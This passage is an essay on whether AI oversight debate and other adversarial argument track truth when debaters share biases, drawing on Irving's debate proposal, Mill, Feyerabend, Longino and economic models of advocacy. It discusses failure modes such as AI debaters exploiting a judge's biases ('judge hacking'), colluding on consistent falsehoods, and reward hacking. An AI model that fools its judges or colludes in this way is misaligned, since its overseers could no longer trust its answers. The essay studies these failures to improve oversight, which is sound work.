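# Whether Adversarial Argument Tracks Truth When the Debaters Share the Same Biases

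## What a contest of arguments is, and what it means for both sides to share a bias

In adversarial argument, two sides argue for opposing answers to a question and a third party decides between them. Courts work this way, as do some methods for checking the output of AI systems. The third party usually knows less about the matter than the two sides do, and relies on each to expose the other's mistakes. This is reasonable when the two sides make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Opposing lawyers may have learned the same doctrines at the same schools, and two AI debaters may be copies of a single model.

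In February 2026, for example, social media users shared a question for chat assistants: if you want to wash your car and the nearest car wash is only 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original post showed replies from four assistants, all of which advised walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of the question twenty times without further instructions and got the wrong answer every time.

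Suppose two copies of that model argue the question before a judge. Each would say "walk" if asked alone. If each copy may pick its own answer, the judge will probably hear two arguments for walking. If the organiser tells one copy to argue for driving, at least one of them has the job of noticing where the car is. It may still fail to notice, or notice and fail to persuade the judge.

### The parts of a contest

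A contest of arguments has two debaters, a judge, a verdict and a rule for rewarding the debaters. The debaters and the judge can be people or AI models. The contest is adversarial because the rule rewards the debater the judge sides with and penalizes the other.

Oversight debate uses a contest of arguments between two AI debaters, decided by a weaker judge, to check or train AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic version as a way to train systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly.

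1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, under an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

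Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge might favour Bob at first. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant to holidays. It stops when one agent no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, so the judge has to settle only the last point in dispute. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues support partly by analogy to complexity theory. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

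*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a current form of the game, in which one model plays both parts. The model solves a mathematics problem as Alice, then writes a critique of the solution as Bob, using the same weights but a different prompt. The judge, a weaker model that does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Breaking the word limits or format rules carries separate penalties. Each player also reasons before it writes, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning.

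In self-play, one model is trained by playing both sides against itself. Irving and colleagues reasonably wanted this because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute, and giving both players the same weights is the easy way to match their strength. But sharing weights also makes their errors alike, which causes most of the difficulty with shared bias in AI debate.

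Designers also differ over who picks the sides. In the original game, neither agent has to defend an answer it rejects, so the two may agree. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, instead guaranteed disagreement by randomly assigning one debater to the correct answer and the other to a wrong one. Their judge reports a probability for each answer, and debater $i$ scores $\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge stops at 80% for A and 20% for B, debater A scores about −0.32 and debater B about −2.32. The judge's score is the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. The judge therefore does best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping once another round is unlikely to add much. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak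 Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take a middle course in which a proposer defends its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree.

The usual way to measure what an opponent contributes is to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer to the judge. Michael and colleagues assign the adviser the correct answer half of the time and a wrong one the other half, let the judge ask questions, and double the adviser's length limits so that the judge can receive as much argument per round as in a debate. They intend this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. Elasky and colleagues object that an adviser who must defend an answer it would not endorse may be artificially weak, which would make debate look better by comparison. In their "open" consultancy, the adviser argues for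 its own answer. The open version seems better for studying shared errors, because any mistake the adviser defends is then the model's own.

In AI research, "debate" can also mean consensus debate, in which several models exchange answers and reasons and then settle on a common answer, as in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and the work that followed it. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) sets out the procedure. In round 0, each of $n$ models answers the question. In every later round, each model sees the question and all the answers from the previous round, then answers again. The process ends after $T$ rounds or as soon as the models agree. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), most studies of this kind use either copies of one model or several models of similar ability.

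A consensus debate does not reward any model for objecting. If five copies of a model that always answers "walk" debate the car-wash question, they agree in round 0 and the debate ends before any of them objects. An oversight debate on the same question at least rewards one debater for disagreeing. Findings about one procedure can therefore be applied to the other only with care.

### Five things that go by the name of "the same bias"

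The plainest is a shared false belief, a wrong answer that both debaters would give if asked alone. "Belief" need not mean anything deeper than that. The car-wash answer is an example. Estornell and Liu offer a formal version for language models. Suppose that a true concept $\theta^*$ gives rise to a range of questions $x$. A model with parameters $\phi$ has a misconception about $\theta^*$ if some wrong concept $\theta'$ satisfies

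$$P_{x\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\,P(x\mid\theta',\phi) > P(x\mid\theta^*,\phi)\,\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model has a misconception when it treats the wrong concept as the better explanation for more than half of the questions that come from the true concept. Several models share the misconception when the same wrong concept, $\theta'$, misleads all of them. Estornell and Liu expect this to be common because models learn from much the same data.

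Two models that don't make all the same errors can still have correlated errors, meaning that they err on the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. A stricter measure, used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that pick evenly and independently among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A higher rate suggests a common cause, though not necessarily common training, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more tempting.

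A shared blind spot is a flaw or objection that neither debater can find, even when rewarded for looking. An example would be a faulty step in a long proof that both copies miss however often they reread it. The car-wash error does not seem to be a blind spot in this sense. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which fall for such questions can often supply the missing common sense when asked for it outside the misleading framing, so they have the knowledge but don't use it. The difference matters in practice because a reward for disagreeing might lead a debater to use knowledge it already has, but no reward will produce an objection it is unable to find.

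Debaters can also share standards of good argument. For example, both may mistake a long, technical answer for a careful one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways such standards mislead judges: they lean towards whatever they heard first (anchoring), equate length with quality, mistake jargon for expertise, and accept fallacies as sound reasoning. Debaters that learned to argue by winning the approval of similar readers may well have picked up the same biases.

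Debaters can share an interest in one outcome regardless of what they believe. Two forensic experts can testify for opposite parties while both earn their living from the same technique, and neither will be keen to question it. Irving and colleagues worry that if designers rewarded both AI agents in a debate for seeming honest, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the agents could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but all false.

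Last, the judge may share the debaters' bias. For example, they may all assume that supersonic airliners never existed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses this belief to show how a general error makes particular ones easier to accept. Someone who thinks the airliners never existed will more readily believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it constrained an existing market. An AI judge may also favor models similar to itself, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) calls affinity bias.

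### The chain behind a correct verdict

Suppose one debater is arguing for a wrong answer. For the judge to reach the right verdict because of the argument, and not by guessing or already knowing the answer, the opponent must have reason to attack, be able to argue the other side well, find the flaw, show it in a form the judge can check, and be believed. Even if each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, all five succeed only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

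Each kind of shared bias does its main damage at a different link. The rule of reward should give debaters a reason to attack, but a shared interest can remove that reason, so the two forensic experts may fight hard over everything except the technique. A shared false belief can also do some harm here if the debaters choose their own answers and choose the same one.

But a shared bias mainly affects how well debaters can argue the other side. When both favour the wrong answer, the debater assigned to it defends what it would have said anyway, while its opponent must defend the right answer without believing it. That opponent may argue feebly or drift towards the other side. To guard against drift, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on a single position in different words. Their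 paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), examines what the debaters believe, whereas earlier studies had looked mostly at the judge's prior beliefs.

A debater can argue competently for the right answer without finding the flaw in the wrong one. A copy told to defend driving could say that it might rain, or that driving is quicker. In a variation by Li and colleagues, the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash. Walking is then the right answer, yet the points about rain and speed apply as well as before. Only the point about where the car must be separates the two cases. A shared blind spot keeps the debater from finding that point, even when it has every reason to attack and argues fluently.

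Once the opponent has found a flaw, it must present that flaw in a form the judge can use. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They must keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns a single inference that the judge can check without understanding its terms. The judge must also do the checking, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge who treats the critic's words as claims to verify from one who merely summarises them as testimony. Shared standards of argument do harm at this stage, because debaters that both prize length and technical vocabulary are likely to bury the decisive step in long, technical arguments, and neither has much reason to object to the other's style.

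Liu and colleagues point out that even a plain, checkable objection has no effect if the judge doesn't recognize it as an objection. Irving and colleagues ask what happens when a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. People are prone to belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they accept its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows. A bias that the judge also holds therefore stops the judge from recognizing the objection, and it gives the debater on the wrong side something to exploit. Winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right is known as judge hacking. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias, but a vote helps only to the extent that the judges do not all start from the same belief.

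## Mill on the collision of opinions and the errors a whole age shares

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that nobody should have the power to silence an opinion, because people correct their errors by hearing objections to them. But Mill also thought that whole ages make mistakes together, and in such an age the people who should be objecting may share the mistake.

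Mill was defending free public discussion, which is looser than a contest before a judge. Nobody assigns the sides or rewards the winner, and the closest thing to a judge is a listener who hasn't taken a side. But he relies on the same hope that opponents will expose each other's errors, and he is unusually specific about when it is reasonable.

### How collision is supposed to help

Mill considers three cases, in which the silenced opinion is true, false or partly true. Finocchiaro (2005), in *Mill's On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, reconstructs the chapter as one argument for each case, along with replies to ten objections.

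If the silenced opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to exchange an error for a truth. The people who silence it are sure that it is false, but Mill replies that they are assuming their own infallibility. By this he means that they decide the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not that they feel certain. One objection is that governments have to act on fallible judgement when they set taxes or go to war, so they should be able to do the same when they ban a harmful doctrine. Mill answers that we may act on an opinion because everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has managed to, and a ban removes that reason. Criticism can therefore reveal an error, and when it doesn't, it gives people grounds for relying on the opinion.

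Mill thinks that on any question that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only comparatively capable. He argues that we can make up for this by correcting our mistakes through discussion and experience. We need both, because the meaning of most facts isn't clear until someone explains it.

In the second case, the silenced opinion is false and the accepted one is true. Mill still wants people to hear the false one, because those who never meet an opponent end up holding the truth as a "dead dogma". They first lose sight of the grounds for it. In geometry all the argument is on one side, so a student can learn the proofs without hearing anyone deny the theorems. On most other subjects, much of the case for an opinion is showing what is wrong with the alternatives. Someone who believes that the earth goes round the sun, but can't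 say why a geocentric explanation of the same observations fails, doesn't understand the grounds of the belief. Finocchiaro takes Mill to mean that we always assess reasons by comparison, so good reasons for an opinion are ones that are better than the reasons for its opposite.

Mill argues that people who never have to defend an opinion forget the grounds for it and then its meaning. His example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed but judged their own conduct by the customs of their nation or class. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against enemies, had a much livelier sense of what it meant.

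Mill thinks the third case, in which each side has part of the truth, is the most common. The unpopular opinion then supplies what the popular one leaves out. In the eighteenth century, he says, nearly all educated people admired modern civilisation and overestimated how far they had advanced beyond the ancients. Rousseau attacked this view with paradoxes. Mill thinks the prevailing opinions were nearer the truth overall than Rousseau's, but that the attack was still useful because it made people revise their shared view to include truths it had lacked, about the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisies of artificial society. He sees the same process in politics, where a party of order and a party of reform keep each other within reason.

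### The conditions Mill sets

Mill thinks people must hear opposing arguments from those "who actually believe them" and who will do their utmost for them, so that they meet the opposing view in its most persuasive form. A believer knows what made the view convincing and is unlikely to settle for a version that is easy to refute. It isn't enough for people to hear the arguments from their own teachers, who will supply refutations along with them. The objector must also be able to answer back, because otherwise nobody can know whether a reply to the objection was satisfactory.

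Mill also says that in a society that punishes heresy with disapproval, thinkers keep their real grounds to themselves and try to fit their conclusions to premises they have privately given up. They choose arguments to suit their hearers instead of the ones that convinced them. A debater who earns a reward only when the judge agrees is in a similar position.

When a truth has no real opponents left, Mill recommends inventing some and giving them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. He notes that even the Catholic Church hears a devil's advocate before it declares someone a saint. Psychologists have since tested how well an invented opponent replaces a real one. Mill names two older substitutes for real opponents, Socrates's cross-examinations and the disputations of medieval schools, which trained pupils to defend their own opinion and refute the opposing one.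 He thinks the disputations had an "incurable defect", because the pupils took their premises from authority. They could argue hard without ever reaching an error in those premises. The opponents shared a bias, and Mill evidently didn't expect more vigorous argument to cure it.

Mill concedes that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. Discussion among people who already agree can also harden their views. Mill thinks free discussion benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". His account therefore resembles a debate before a judge, where the argument can do some good even if neither debater changes their mind. But he adds that few people can judge fairly between two sides when only one has an advocate, so every side needs one. A bystander who takes the partisans' common assumptions for granted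 may not be disinterested, even without having picked a side.

Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, an essay on updating Mill's views, points to the rules of conduct at the end of the chapter, which require people who argue to state their opponents' opinions honestly and hold back nothing that favours their opponents. A zero-sum contest encourages the opposite. Turner also stresses that Mill's case is contingent. If free discussion stopped people learning from one another in some circumstances, Mill would have had to take that seriously.

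Mill addresses shared bias most directly when he discusses agreement. People who distrust their own judgement tend to trust "the world", by which they mean their party, sect, church or class. They forget that the causes which made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists or Confucians in Peking. If a thousand Anglicans agree because they had the same upbringing, their agreement doesn't amount to a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Mill says that ages are as fallible as individuals, and that every age has held opinions that later ones found absurd. Even very able people share the errors of their age. Mill's most striking example is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considers the wisest and gentlest of rulers. Marcus believed it was his duty to persecute the Christians, because he thought that reverence for the received gods held society together and couldn't see what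 would replace it.

Mill accepts that truth can lose. In 1644 John Milton had asked, rhetorically, who ever knew truth to lose in a free and open encounter. Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, finds scant evidence for Milton's optimism. Mill addresses a different claim, made by Samuel Johnson, that truth always survives persecution. He calls it a pleasant falsehood. By his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He argues that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will generally stop the spread of either. Truth's one real advantage is that people can keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it.

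### When nobody holds the missing truth

In Mill's main examples, Socrates, the early Christians and Rousseau already have a truth that others lack, and the danger is that nobody will listen to them. When everyone shares the same bias, there may be no dissenter who has the missing truth.

In the first case, freedom of discussion then removes an obstacle without supplying the objection. Mill more or less accepts this. If we keep the debate open, he writes, we may hope to find a better truth "when the human mind is capable of receiving it", and until then we have done the best we can. But criticism was also meant to give us grounds for relying on whatever survives it, and shared bias weakens those grounds. Suppose that we start out 60% confident in an opinion, that critics would refute it with probability $d$ if it were false, and that they never refute a true one. If the opinion survives,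 our confidence should be

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{survives}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4(1-d)}.$$

If confidence in an opinion starts at 60% and critics fail to refute it, confidence rises to about 88% if they would have caught an error 80% of the time. It rises only to 62.5% if they would have caught it 10% of the time, and stays at 60% if they share a bias that would have kept them from seeing it. More critics help only to the extent that they fail independently. Ten critics who each have an independent 20% chance of spotting the error raise confidence to about 93%, while ten who always miss the same things raise it to about 65%, the same as one critic would. Mill is right that an unrefuted opinion deserves more trust than one that nobody may question, but how much more depends on how likely the critics were to find the error.

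The hope that a later generation will rediscover the truth has the same weakness. If each generation independently has a 5% chance of producing someone who finds it, the chance that at least one of twenty generations will do so is about 64%. But if something common to every generation hides the truth, waiting longer doesn't help, just as Jo got no closer to the right answer by repeating the car-wash question to one model.

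Mill's second case holds up better because it assumes that the accepted opinion is true, so nobody has to find a missing one. People who agree on a truth can still learn its grounds by inventing objections to it. But they can't tell from the inside whether their shared opinion is true. If it is false, they may discover that its grounds are weak, or they may only learn to defend the error fluently. Mill says that the end of controversy is as dangerous when the settled opinion is wrong as it is healthy when the opinion is right.

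In the third case, collision can combine fragments of the truth only if somebody holds each fragment. Two parties that see different halves can correct each other, but their argument won't supply what both of them miss. Mill gives an example, though he uses it for another purpose. He describes Christian morality as largely a protest against paganism, yet he also says that St Paul's advice took the existing morality of the Greeks and Romans for granted, to the point of seeming to sanction slavery. Christians and pagans could have argued for a long time without either side questioning slavery.

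### Whether free competition favours the truth

Even when opponents do differ, Mill's argument supports less than people often think. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, points out that Mill treats true, false and partly true opinions as the only possibilities. By "discussion" Mill must therefore mean stating and considering claims that can be true or false. Burning a flag isn't such a claim, though a satirical cartoon may help people think about one. Mill also argues only from the value of knowledge, which can conflict with other goods. In another article, for instance, he would not let the press publish even true accusations about acts that are private by nature.

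Macleod leaves open whether Mill thinks free discussion is necessary for knowledge or promotes it, and this question matters more for adversarial argument. Mill sometimes says one and sometimes the other, though he never treats discussion as sufficient. Shared bias doesn't affect the claim that discussion is necessary, because people who all make the same mistake still need to be free to hear the first person who stops making it. But whether discussion promotes knowledge depends on who is taking part.

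Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made a bolder claim, now familiar in American law, when he wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance in the competition of the market. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) use economics to examine the thesis that people would end up with more true beliefs if only market forces regulated speech. They conclude that the thesis fails, partly because it misunderstands what competitive markets maximise. In standard theory, a perfectly competitive market is efficient at giving people what they want and can pay for. It doesn't maximise the supply of any particular good, so it will supply reassurance instead of truth if that is what people prefer.

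Real markets are also imperfect, and speech is an especially awkward product. Buyers can taste fruit, but they typically agree to a price for information before knowing what it is and, as Goldman and Cox add, may be unable to tell whether it is true even after receiving it. Sellers sometimes have reason to reveal the facts about their goods, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. But Goldman and Cox note that this works only in special circumstances, where someone can verify the disclosures and punish lies. *The Worst Test of Truth* makes a related argument from fraud and securities law, which regulates information more heavily in markets than elsewhere on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying truth.

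A shared bias makes the problem worse. If buyers and sellers believe the same falsehood, buyers don't look for a correction and sellers don't think to offer one. A contest before a judge has an advantage over an open market because the judge has to hear both sides, but a judge who can't check a claim is in much the same position as the buyer.

### Facts that only a rival theory brings to light

Mill thought that facts need someone to interpret them. *Against Method*, by the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend (1993), shows how easily scientists can keep theories that facts contradict. Newton held that light consists of very thin rays. The surface of a mirror is rough compared with such rays, so on his theory a mirror should look like a wall. Newton kept the theory and assumed that some power spread evenly over the surface reflects the light. His teacher Isaac Barrow found that a rule of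 optics gave the wrong distance for objects seen through a lens, but declared that neither this nor any other difficulty would make him renounce what he knew to be reasonable.

A conflicting fact, then, often isn't enough to make people doubt a theory. In an earlier paper Feyerabend had asked what guarantees that anyone can still point to facts inconsistent with a theory that pervades everything its supporters think. His answer was "theoretical pluralism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* describes as the view that scientists should construct and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to maximise the chances of falsifying existing ones. From 1970 he drew on Mill's chapter to defend this view.

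His best-known example is Brownian motion, which Sirtes and Oberheim reconstruct in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*. In 1828 the botanist Robert Brown described tiny particles that jiggle constantly when suspended in a liquid. The second law of thermodynamics, in its classical form, rules out a machine that draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns it all into work. If the liquid's own heat keeps the particle moving, the particle is such a machine and the law is false. But nobody could show directly that heat was the source. A direct test would have required exact measurements of the particle's motion, the energy it spent pushing through the liquid, and the tiny loss of heat in the liquid around it. The instruments would have disturbed what they measured, and they couldn't measure heat precisely enough. Defenders of the classical theory could therefore attribute the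 motion to small currents, surface tension or static electricity.

According to the rival theory, heat is the motion of molecules. Molecules strike the particle unevenly from all sides, so it should wander at random, and in 1905 Einstein calculated how far. The mean squared distance that it moves along one axis grows in proportion to time,

$$\langle x^2\rangle = 2Dt,$$

where $D$ depends on, among other things, the temperature, the liquid's viscosity and the particle's size. An experimenter could check this with a microscope and a clock, without measuring any flow of heat. Einstein said in advance what each result would mean. Success would show that classical thermodynamics doesn't hold precisely even for bodies visible under a microscope, and failure would count heavily against the molecular theory. Between 1908 and 1911 Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading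 opponent of atoms, came to accept that the classical theory had only limited validity.

People had watched this motion for most of a century without a theory that would let them work out which measurement mattered. Einstein was looking for evidence of atoms, not trying to attack thermodynamics, and he later recalled deriving the motion without knowing that observers had long been familiar with it. The decisive objection came from someone who held a different theory and was working on his own problem. A believer in the classical theory who was told to argue against it might not have come up with the same objection.

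Sirtes and Oberheim use the example against Thomas Kuhn, who held that a community working within a single paradigm, or shared set of basic assumptions, generates its own anomalies when it can't solve some of its puzzles. If he is right, evidence can surprise people who share the same assumptions. The philosopher Ronald Laymon argued in 1977 that it did in this case. In 1888 Louis Gouy had tested possible outside influences one by one and found that the motion didn't vary with any of them. He concluded that the particles move in a closed system, which contradicts the second law without relying on Einstein's theory.

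Sirtes and Oberheim answer that Gouy couldn't be sure he had excluded every outside source of energy. X-rays, for example, weren't discovered until 1895. Gouy was also a fervent atomist, so he already had the rival theory in mind, and his results did not convince the scientists who rejected atoms. As late as 1904 Henri Poincaré, after presenting Gouy's experiments, said that the classical principles might still survive intact.

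These replies weaken Laymon's objection but don't refute it. Gouy's belief in atoms doesn't prove that only a believer in atoms could have done his experiments or seen that the results were awkward. Sirtes and Oberheim accept that Gouy forced defenders of the classical theory to treat the motion as a possible refutation. So evidence can probably surprise people who agree, although they may need a rival theory to interpret it. They also need new evidence, which Gouy could get by running another experiment but two debaters can't get by rereading a fixed text.

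### Assumptions that every critic shares

Feyerabend was mostly concerned with grand theories of nature. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, finds a similar difficulty in ordinary reasoning from evidence. The data may show a correlation, for example, while the hypothesis asserts a cause. A background assumption has to connect the two, so people who assume different things can take the same data to support different hypotheses. If recorded crime rises after a city hires more police, someone who assumes that the records track actual crime will conclude that the new police aren't deterring it, while someone who assumes that more police record more of the crimes that happen anyway will conclude very little about deterrence. If both debaters make the first assumption, they may argue about why the police have failed without questioning whether they have.

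Longino's remedy is criticism from people with different points of view. She sets four conditions for a community whose agreement deserves to count as knowledge:

1. It has publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. Its members appeal to public standards, which they can also criticise.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from a dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from power or exclusion.

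Under these conditions, Longino says, no set of assumptions dominates merely because it is common or invisible. The first three conditions aren't enough, because a community can have open forums, responsive members and clear standards and still never discuss an assumption that all its members make. Exposing such an assumption depends mainly on the fourth condition, which succeeds only if some of the people it brings in don't share the assumption. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, accordingly describes Longino as arguing that a diversity of investigators is the way to make scientific knowledge objective.

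But diversity corrects a shared error only if the critics differ on the assumption that causes it, and the community can't easily check this because it doesn't know which assumption that is. Longino allows that useful criticism may come from an indeterminate number of viewpoints. Her fourth condition forbids a community to exclude any of them arbitrarily, but it can't bring in a viewpoint that nobody holds.

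Critics also need something in common with the people they criticise. Kuhn thought that when two communities share too few premises, each argues for its theory in a way that seems circular to the other. Public standards can help. Longino cites feminist scientists who attacked research claiming biological causes for differences between the sexes. They brought different assumptions about gender, but they argued that the research had faulty designs or improper statistics, which mainstream scientists also counted as faults. Perrin's measurements helped in a similar way, because people who disagreed about atoms could agree on where a particle had moved. Opponents seem most likely to correct each other when they accept the same standards of evidence but make different assumptions. Two copies of one AI model easily share standards of evidence, but they will often share assumptions too.

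## What paying the two sides to disagree achieves

Lawyers don't have to believe in a client's case to find flaws in the other side's, because the fee gives them a reason to look. If this is true of debaters in general, it may not matter much that two copies of an AI model would give the same wrong answer when asked alone. The copy rewarded for defeating that answer will look for whatever is wrong with it, because its reward doesn't depend on its own opinion.

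Economists have worked out in some detail when this reasoning holds. In their models, "bias" means an interest in the outcome, so an expert witness who wants high damages is biased even if they know exactly what the damages should be. Two experts who want opposite verdicts have opposed biases but may share every mistaken belief. The models give good reasons for paying two sides to disagree, but they mostly assume that somebody in the contest knows the truth or can find it.

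### Why a copy would attack its own answer

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but say this has to be tested empirically in each setting. If the claim holds, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who points out the lie, and two debaters who play as well as possible will both try to tell the truth convincingly.

The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer. Suppose Alice's answer contains a flaw, and Kenton and colleagues' judge would give her seven of its eight votes if nobody mentioned it but only two if Bob did. By mentioning the flaw, Bob raises his share from 1/8 to 6/8, and Alice loses what he gains. Bob's gain is the same whether or not the two have the same weights, and whichever answer he would have given if asked alone.

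Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays at a superhuman level. But a second copy of AlphaZero can look for the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to see which copy has the higher score. The copies have the same knowledge, but each still exploits the other's mistakes because a copy can win only if the other loses.

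Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. One player had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. The judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. Both players used the same search method, so they were equally skilled.

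Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, the honest player would have to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. The honest player had the motive and the knowledge to refute the lie but no way to prove that it was false.

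The experiment supports the claim about lies but provides little evidence about shared errors, because the honest player always had the right answer. A lie is something the speaker knows to be false, so when two copies both believe you should walk to the car wash, the one that says so isn't lying. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they say would make intentional lies trivial to discover. But if Bob read Alice's activations in the car-wash case, he would find only the belief he holds himself.

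So the case for reward needs a stronger claim, that refuting an error is easier than defending it even for a debater who shares it. Reward helps up to a point, because it gives Bob a reason to test an answer he would otherwise have accepted. In the example above, he gets 0.625 for exposing the flaw. If he has a 40% chance of finding it, a search is worth 0.25 on average. If his chance is 2%, a search is worth about 0.01, and if neither debater can see the flaw, a search is worth nothing.

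### Parties who know the truth and may want to hide it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. A sophisticated judge who knows what the parties want and what kind of evidence they could have may not need competition. Such a judge assumes the worst when a party is silent, as buyers do with a silent seller, so even a single party has to disclose its evidence.

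A naive judge takes the evidence at face value and doesn't ask what is missing. Competition isn't generally enough to protect this judge, but Milgrom and Roberts find that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Suppose a judge has to award damages between 0 and 100 and will award 50 if nobody proves anything. The claimant wants as much as possible, the defendant wants to pay as little as possible, and both know the right figure. If it is 70, the claimant proves it, and if it is 30, the defendant does. The judge gets the right answer every time without needing to be clever. If both parties wanted a high award, neither would reveal that the right figure was 30.

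Now suppose the claimant had an old injury that neither side knows about, and that it lowers the correct figure from 70 to 30. The claimant proves 70 with documents that both sides have. The defendant would benefit from proving 30 but has no evidence for it. The parties' interests are as opposed as before, but the judge's figure is 40 too high. A sophisticated judge may even be more confident in the mistake, because a judge who assumes that the defendant knows everything relevant will take the lack of a reply as confirmation.

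*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a judge who consults two experts in turn, neither of whom can prove what they say. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both never helps. If they are biased in opposite directions, it always helps, though one statement from each can't reveal the whole truth. An extended debate, in which the experts can also rebut each other, may reveal it.

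This is a strong result for opposed interests, since it needs no documents and no honest party. But the judge can learn only what the experts believe. If both sincerely believe that the right figure is 70 when it is 30, even the best possible debate between them will only remove each side's exaggeration and lead the judge to 70.

A judge can also compare two experts' reports. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study experts who choose what to investigate and then give advice, without being able to commit in advance to telling the truth. They show that when the judge can check one expert's advice against the other's, there is an equilibrium in which an expert does as well as if they could have made that commitment. The check works against an expert who departs from the truth while the other reports it. But if both experts make the same honest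 mistake, their reports will match, and the judge may well count the match in their favour.

### Paying people to search

So far the parties have already had their information. In practice somebody has to look for it, and paying two sides has its clearest advantage in that search. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search better than one neutral investigator when pay can depend on the verdict but not on how hard anyone worked.

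Suppose a case may have evidence for the claimant, for the defendant, for both or for neither. If evidence turns up for only one side, the judge decides for that side. If it turns up for both or neither, the judge chooses a compromise. An investigator who has found evidence for the claimant then has a reason to stop, because finding evidence for the defendant too would lead to the same verdict as doing no work.

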